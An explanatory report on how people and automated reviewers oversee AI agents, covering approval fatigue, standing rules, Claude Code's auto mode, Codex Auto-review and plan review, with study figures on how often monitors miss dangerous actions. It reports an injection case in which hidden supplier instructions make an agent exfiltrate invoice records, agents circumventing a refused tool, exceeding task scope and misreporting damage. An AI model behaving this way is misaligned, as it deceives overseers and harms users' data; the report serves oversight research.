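The dialog offers longer-lasting answers only if it can show everything they would allow. Users can give lasting approval with one choice in this dialog, but must go to the settings for a lasting refusal. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, offers both in its dialog.

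Claude Code users can also attach a comment to their answer. When they refuse an action, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. When they approve one, the software runs the action before passing on the comment. If the office assistant worked this way, a bookkeeper who approved a payment and added "but leave out the late fee" would find that the full amount had already been sent.

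### Editing an action before it runs

Some approval requests let the person change the action as well as allow or refuse it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains the two options Amazon gives developers, using an assistant that books time off as an example.

With *user confirmation*, an employee sees a request for three days off and two buttons, "Confirm" and "Reject". If they confirm, the agent submits the request as shown. With *return of control*, the agent prepares the request, but the company's application submits it after showing the employee a form with the number of days and the start date. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date in the form instead of rejecting the request and explaining the mistake to the agent.

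Editing can invalidate checks the agent has already made. The agent may have confirmed that the employee has enough leave for three days, but the employee can then change the request to 100 days in the form. The application therefore has to check the final version itself. Developers also have to do more work to build the form and carry out the action.

An editable form helps people who know the right values. Employees know when they want their holiday to start, and the bookkeeper may spot a wrong amount, but the newcomer cannot correct an account number they have never seen.

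### The argument for asking

In principle, an approval request gives a person a lot of control. The software enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the model remembering an instruction. The person sees what the agent is about to do, understands it, compares it with the task, and refuses if the two don't match. A refusal prevents the harm because the action has not yet run. If Summer Yue's email agent had needed approval for each deletion, it could not have deleted anything on its own after losing her instruction to wait.

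But a failure at any of these steps can let an unwanted action through. Suppose a person reads 80% of requests, understands 80% of those, and recognizes 80% of the unwanted actions they understand. If these chances are independent, the person catches only about half of the unwanted actions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%), even if they refuse every one they recognize.

### How closely people read requests

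Many users admit that they don't read every request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

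Most respondents claimed to save their attention for important requests. About 77% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. This strategy would be sensible if people could carry it out.

A larger survey raises doubts about this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

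Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

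Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how freely they approved actions. The survey cannot show what caused the difference.

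### What approval rates can show

Records of what people click avoid the problems of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they receive. In March, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports almost the same rate for Amazon's agent, Kiro. During one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

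These rates exclude sessions in which people had turned approval requests off. About 13% of the Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval. The people who still answer requests may therefore be more careful than the average user.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. As before, let *p* be the share of unwanted actions, *d* the catch rate and *f* the share of good actions refused. Then:

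share refused = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A 3% refusal rate could come from a reviewer who refuses every unwanted action when 3% of actions are unwanted, or from one who refuses only 15% of them when 20% are unwanted, if neither refuses anything else. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which actions the reviewer should have refused. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests reflexive clicking. By comparison, it says, users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, though a plan may contain more to disagree with than a single action does.

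### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring.

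Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. Some of it may instead arise because testers who approve without reading get through more requests in the same time, so they make up a larger share of those still answering at that point. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

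With this many testers, random variation would shift the overall result by only about two percentage points either way, but the testers may not have behaved like real users. They had no projects of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. Developers working on their own files have more reason to care and a better idea of which files matter. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the experiment might have underestimated or overestimated the catch rate in everyday work.

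Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure for human reviewers, because it was explaining why it would make the automated reviewer the default. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection from hidden instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if those people are much more careful than the average tester.

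People catch more dangerous actions when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two-thirds of the dangerous commands.

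That is nearly five times the catch rate in Anthropic's test, although the commands and the people were different too. Some players did well by blocking almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. An agent whose user blocked safe commands that often at work would constantly have to stop.

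### Habituation before agents

People clicked through dialogs long before agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, trace the problem through earlier research on browsers and phones. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found in a field experiment that people accept a consent dialog with little thought when it resembles familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation.

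But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser security warnings found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design. That is a reason to try improving approval requests before giving up on them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among 400 people who reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Across 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and the number of comments they wrote on specific lines fell by 22%. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

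Reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents' work was usually good. The study does not measure how many faulty changes they let through, so it cannot distinguish justified trust from inattention. Reviewing code also differs from answering an approval request, because a reviewer can read the whole change and no agent is waiting in the middle of a task.

### Knowing what a command will do

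Reading a request closely helps only if it contains enough information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how products present their requests. Some ask "Allow this action?" with no context, while others also explain the risk. The most common form is a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, usually appear for file changes but not when the agent wants to run a command.

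An approval request can show a command accurately without revealing everything the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes what can happen when an agent builds a program from parts that other people have written. One of those parts may contain hidden code that copies the user's login key, but the approval request shows only an ordinary build command.

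Approval requests can also make a simple change hard to recognize. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a small program that began by checking whether the file existed. The user would have to read the code to check that it made the change they had asked for.

The game's results fit this explanation. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. They approved the most-missed command, which ran a script called "analyze", 65% of the time. Players couldn't have found the danger by reading the command alone, but a log just above the request showed that the script would send data to an outside address.

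Before-and-after comparisons may help people review actions more carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. But careful people may be more likely both to inspect comparisons and to review actions closely, so the survey does not prove that showing a comparison would make anyone more careful.

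### What a refusal covers

An approval request usually lets the person block only one tool call. If the agent takes the refusal to mean only that this command was unsuitable, it may look for another way to reach the same result. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that could not open a file with their usual reading tool and opened it with a typed command instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, a bookkeeper who denies a bank transfer may want the agent to correct the amount, or may not want it to pay that invoice at all.

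The software also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends setting a time limit, passing the request to a second reviewer, and usually blocking the action if there is still no answer. An agent that waits forever is safe but can leave a legitimate bill unpaid, while one that goes ahead after an hour would pay a forged bill if the bookkeeper hadn't answered by then.

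According to the same guidance, sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality. Reviewers should also see the reasons for an action, the data behind it and its possible consequences, with the most important points highlighted so that they don't have to search through raw logs. Salerno and colleagues suggest making clear whether the action can be undone.

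### Showing the consequence of the whole task

Even an accurate description of the next step can leave out what makes it harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to email report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks normal, but the request doesn't show that the file's contents came from the full invoice records.

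The researchers designed a request that shows this connection. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word, followed by the history of the file and the exact email the agent would send. A statement just above the buttons says that the attachment contains material from the full invoice records and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The reviewer can check the statement by opening the recorded steps behind it.

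The information comes from a separate program that records what the agent does, not from the agent's own account. This matters because an agent may not know that it has caused harm. Zhong and colleagues found that, in reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, including one that wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the request. Each person made 12 decisions about email, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

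| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

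Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The new layout reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 percentage points compared with the log, but this difference is uncertain because only 20 people used each version. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the plausible range runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People did decide about five seconds faster with the new layout than with the log.

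The one-sentence explanation did not help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

These catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use. People who have just seen several unsafe requests have reason to look for another, whereas a bookkeeper may see hundreds of genuine invoices before a forged one. The participants also received correct statements about the consequences, but the program that produces those statements detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. If it misses one, the reviewer may assume from the lack of a warning that the action is safe.

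A fuller request also takes longer to answer and leads people to refuse more harmless actions. At the study's median times, answering 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the consequence display and 27 minutes with the short description. People refused 14.2% of harmless actions with the consequence display, compared with 8.3% with the short description.

Suppose again that 1% of the office assistant's payments are unwanted, that each unwanted payment would lose $500, and that refusing a good payment costs $50. At the rates in the study, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent an average of $1.54 in losses per request but add $2.89 in costs from wrongly refused payments. Even without counting the extra time, the change would save money only if each unwanted payment lost more than about $940. Both rates would probably be different if unsafe requests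 were rare, but the example suggests reserving the fuller display for large payments and other serious actions.

The display also works best when it can quote a restriction the user has stated. The newcomer who types "pay the printer today" has not stated one, but the approval request could still show that the account number came from an email that arrived this week and differs from the one on last month's payment.

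## Standing rules and automated reviewers

Two mechanisms can reduce how often a person has to approve tool calls. The person can set a *standing rule* that decides a whole class of calls in advance, or an *automated reviewer*, a model that takes the person's place, can judge each call as it comes up. For example, a bookkeeper might set a rule that lets the office assistant pay the printer up to $500, but only to the account on file. An automated reviewer would instead check whether the bookkeeper's instructions cover the proposed payment.

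Many products combine standing rules with automated reviewers. Amazon's Kiro applies the user's rules first. If the user turns on automated review, a model then checks whatever the rules don't cover, and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Giri and Raina report that during one week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. The model sent about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user and blocked fewer than 1%.

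### From a person's wishes to an enforced rule

Besides testing five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let each user set their own permissions. They compared how these systems specify, derive and enforce rules.

A user can specify a rule by writing a sentence, choosing from options such as "always", "once" and "never", filling in a form, or writing code. The software can use the user's choice as it is, translate it into a rule by a fixed procedure, or have a model translate it. In some systems, the user doesn't specify a rule, and a model predicts one from the request. To enforce the rule, ordinary code or a model can check each call, or the software can ask the user.

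A rule can lose some of its meaning when a system applies it. Suppose a bookkeeper writes "never pay anyone new". A model that turns this into code has to decide whether an old supplier with a new account number counts as new. A model that compares each payment with the sentence may judge the same case differently on different days. A menu of "always", "once" and "never" avoids both problems, but the bookkeeper can't express this rule with it.

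Michael and Roesner found that the proposals had three main aims. Twelve tried to reduce the effort required of users, 11 stated rules in precise, formal terms, and 12 used enforcement that produces the same result every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents were better at letting people change their minds, but they tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely see or adjust. In Claude's chat product, Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for every use of a tool. Users might object to a setting that doesn't do what its label says, even if few would mind the unapproved draft itself.

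OpenAI's Codex had a clearer arrangement, with a switch for automated review that was off by default. But the switch covered every tool in the session, so users couldn't turn on automated review for web searches while still deciding on file deletions themselves. Some of these details have probably changed since the tests.

### Rules that allow too much

People who write their own rules often make them very broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program that can run a project's tests can also delete the project.

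OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff who use Codex. It now advises users to allow one precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. But a programmer who follows this advice has to write a new rule for each new command, so someone in a hurry may instead allow everything that starts with "python".

### Yan's comparison of three designs

Most people don't know what a Python command is, so Yan tested standing rules written in everyday terms. In August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day started with email and calendar tasks, followed by a trip to the airport and then tidying up. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

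People in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fit none of these kinds and ran automatically for this group.

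| | Approve everything | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved everything (plausible range 8 to 32 points). The gap with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups. People's ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between groups, and writing rules did not reliably save time in a session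 this short.

Participants still made most of the decisions case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group's 35 people each faced seven overreach actions, 245 in all. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 came back as approval requests, and people approved 133. Even if the group had blocked the 15 that ran automatically, it would have stopped only 46% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

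It isn't clear why people who set standing rules approved so many requests. They had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. For the public post about traveling, it was 48%, compared with 21% among people who reviewed every action. People who had banned a category never saw requests in it, so those requests went to people more willing to approve them. This could raise the approval rates, but it can't explain the lower total of blocked actions, because that total counts banned actions as blocked. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt they had been careful enough, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

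Participants' earlier judgments provide more evidence about why they chose "ask". Before the simulated day, they judged two examples in each category. In 66 of the 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers, and in 53 of those 66 they went on to choose "ask". This was sensible for a category like spending money, which included both an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had requested. But both of the private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, though they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

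Yan therefore suggests that software should propose narrower rules based on a person's repeated decisions. For example, after the bookkeeper approved several payments to the printer, the assistant could offer to allow payments to that account and keep asking about others. It would still ask the bookkeeper about the forged invoice, because the account number on it is new.

The automated reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46% of the overreach it had flagged. If it had blocked those 10 actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions the tasks required.

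Yan assigned only the first recruits to groups at random. Later recruits all joined the group that wrote its own rules, to bring its size closer to the others. The result was similar among the first 94 participants, although only 16 of them had set rules. Participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and they had only four broad categories to work with. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Some of the overreach may have been welcome, such as the call to the airport that most people allowed.

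### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than the reviewer in Yan's experiment, because it can block an action without asking anyone. Anthropic released it as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

Fixed rules first let through the actions least likely to do harm. These are reading and searching, actions the user has specifically allowed, and edits to files in the project folder, which programmers can usually inspect and reverse later. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including typed commands, web requests and calls to connected services. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let every Python program run, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip review.

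The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tells it to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else.

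When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

### What the companies measured

The review starts with a quick check that leans toward blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders only what the quick one flagged. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the actions it should have stopped. Adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted for far fewer interruptions.

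The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but the 17% comes from only 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

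An automated reviewer can be worth using even at this error rate because it costs little. Suppose it costs one cent per payment, catches 83% of unwanted payments and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones, and each wrongly blocked payment costs $50. For $500 payments, it pays for itself if more than about one in 2,000 is unwanted. A careful person who costs a dollar per payment, catches 90% of unwanted payments and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones is worth the cost only if more than about one in 225 is unwanted. Nearly all of the automated reviewer's cost comes from the payments it wrongly blocks, so a cheaper model would hardly change the result. Error rates from coding may not hold for payments.

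Anthropic published more evidence in August, from an experiment with paid testers. The automated reviewer's 89% catch rate did not fall as sessions went on, and the reviewer missed only six commands that a tester had stopped. So if these testers had also checked every command, the catch rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

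Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how clearly the user had asked for it. It rated 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

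This comparison includes real work, unlike the experiment. But users chose which mode to run, and those who turned on auto mode may have worked on different projects or been more experienced. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they aren't the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session. A model graded the sessions, and its mistakes could have favored either mode.

OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, relies more on a sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user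 faced three interruptions instead of 720. In a test with invented cases of agents overstepping, the reviewer denied 90.3%. That is close to Anthropic's 89%, but each company used its own test.

### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well its products resist hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model running with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

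Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) chose their own tests and got much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the request didn't specify exactly what the agent could change. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went beyond the correct answer. More than a third of all the changes were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed. The researchers stress that these tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

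Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%), and the one in Codex 78 of 84 (93%). No reviewer blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. The reviewers' decisions were also inconsistent. On three passes over the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16.

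*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, which covered 682 coding tasks in which an agent could easily do damage. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent that needed no approval. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, and the agent without approval ran in different software. The result is therefore a rough test of auto mode's design and doesn't measure the product customers use.

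Wu, Chen and colleagues blame most of the remaining harm on the fact that a command's text doesn't show everything it will do, which is also a problem for people answering approval requests. The same clean-up command may remove only leftover files in one project but source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives the reviewer a summary of what changed, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks. In another set of tasks, where the harm came from a tool the user had asked the agent to run, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

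The office assistant could use this method to test a change to a spreadsheet, but not to pay the printer. A bank transfer moves real money as soon as it runs, so discarding the isolated copy doesn't reverse it.

### Limits the user never stated

Yang and colleagues also examined why the reviewers approved so many out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The correct answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved this.

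Calling these the reviewer's mistakes is a little unfair, because the rule wasn't available to it. Switching to a stronger model didn't help either. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more after the switch. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software counts a refusal as a block. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and judging what the user intended. Both findings could be right if the extra ability helps only when the request contains enough information to judge by.

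Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, naming whose files the agent could delete and from which part of the project. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: before | After | Authorized actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

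Changes to a reviewer usually reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as the second stage of auto mode did. Here both kinds fell, although the drop in Codex's wrongly blocked actions could be due to chance. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the added rules.

The researchers took the added rules from the answer key, which users don't have, so these results are close to the best that a clear rule could produce. The bookkeeper could probably write "pay only suppliers we have paid before, and only to the account on file", but the newcomer wouldn't know that this is the company's practice, so someone else has to write the rule once, where it applies to every request. Standing rules and automated reviewers therefore work better together. The rule supplies facts about the company that a model can't guess, and the reviewer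 applies them to cases that "allow" or "never" doesn't fit.

### Who controls the reviewer

A person who lets a model approve actions no longer decides on each one. They can still have control if they decide what the model should block, can find out what it did, and can turn it off.

Anthropic wrote most of the criteria for auto mode. The reviewer interprets actions and consent according to fixed instructions that users can't edit. Users can change which services count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to make. The default list blocks more than 20 kinds of action. A company can also add actions that the reviewer must refuse even when an employee asks for them. But the newcomer will probably use the existing settings, and may not know whether the employer or Anthropic decided what the assistant may do.

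Products also differ in what they show people about automated reviews. Kiro's command-line version marks an action as "Approved for you" when the model has allowed it. Codex saves a transcript of each review on the user's computer, and OpenAI suggests having Codex analyze these transcripts before changing any rules. Claude's chat product didn't notify Michael and Roesner when it approved the email draft. A record helps only if someone reads it, but the bookkeeper wouldn't need to read all of it. Checking 20 of the week's approved payments would take a few minutes and might reveal a mistake the reviewer keeps making.

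According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user can switch from auto mode back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organization. Anthropic can also turn it off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start with manual approval. While auto mode is on, "ask" and "deny" rules still apply, and an action doesn't run if the reviewer fails to give a verdict.

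People who never open the settings get the default mode. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan unless the user or organization has chosen otherwise. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. But sessions start with manual approval at organizations that use Claude Code with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

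The evidence for auto mode is weaker outside coding. Anthropic notes that its August data apply specifically to Claude Code. Mistakes in email and web forms are also often harder to undo than mistakes in code. When Anthropic updated Claude's browser extension in August, 9to5Mac reported that a separate check reviews consequential actions if the user turns on automatic approval, but Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data.

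The company could set up the office assistant in a similar way. The reviewer would handle searches and routine file changes, the bank would enforce a payment limit, and the bookkeeper would approve any payment to a new account. In Yan's experiment, "ask" rules failed mostly because people used them for nearly everything and then approved most of the requests. If only new accounts trigger a request, the bookkeeper may see two or three a month and have time to phone the printer about each one.

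## Reviewing plans, stopping the system and undoing its work

Approval requests, standing rules and automated reviewers control whether each tool call may run. But a bookkeeper who asks the office assistant to enter 30 invoices into a spreadsheet may care less about any one step than about whether the assistant is doing the job the right way. The bookkeeper can read the assistant's plan before it starts, check the first few entries, stop it if something looks wrong, or restore the old spreadsheet afterwards.

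### Agreeing on a plan

Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project without changing it and then describes what it intends to do. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) explains that developers can then question the plan's assumptions, ask for changes or, in some tools, edit the plan directly. The agent starts coding once the developer accepts the plan.

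*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tasks on the web. The system, a research prototype from Microsoft, first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then shows a list of steps that the user can rewrite, discuss in the chat or accept. A request for a Surface laptop charger is clear, for example, but if the plan is to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change that step. If the agent replans later, the user has to accept the new plan too.

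Mozannar and colleagues tested how much this help improves results by giving Magentic-UI 162 research questions and having a second language model play the user. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve them. Planning doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the simulated user could also help during the task and supplied the final answer in 18% of cases.

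Twelve real people then used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium tickets at the same time. Seven described editing plans before the work started, usually to add their own preferences. Several found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it left out their changes. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

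### Why people reject more plans than actions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. This could be because people judge plans better or because plans are more often wrong. The length of plans could also explain the gap. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, and rejected a plan when they objected to any of its steps, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps.

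Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has changed nothing yet and can write another. Some users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, like the Magentic-UI users who added preferences. Approval rates also vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans.

In the best evidence on whether people can recognize a bad plan, most people trusted the plan whether it was sound or flawed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. The study scored how well people's trust matched each plan's quality, from 0 to 1. Average scores for the sound plans ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the task and group, but those for the flawed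 plans ranged from 0.03 to 0.27.

About half the participants could edit the plans, and on average their changes made all three good plans worse. Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put two transactions into a single step. The agent never completed that task correctly for people who couldn't edit the plan, but it did for 10% to 13% of those who could. These participants were doing tasks someone else had written, so they may have been less sure what they wanted than people planning their own work.

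In another task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake people couldn't have caught by reviewing the plan. When the agent carried out the steps automatically, 3% to 6% of people got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could step in as it worked.

So the 39% figure is weak evidence that people judge plans well. Reviewing one is still worthwhile when the agent has misunderstood the request, because correcting a sentence of the plan takes less time than redoing the work.

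### What an accepted plan leaves open

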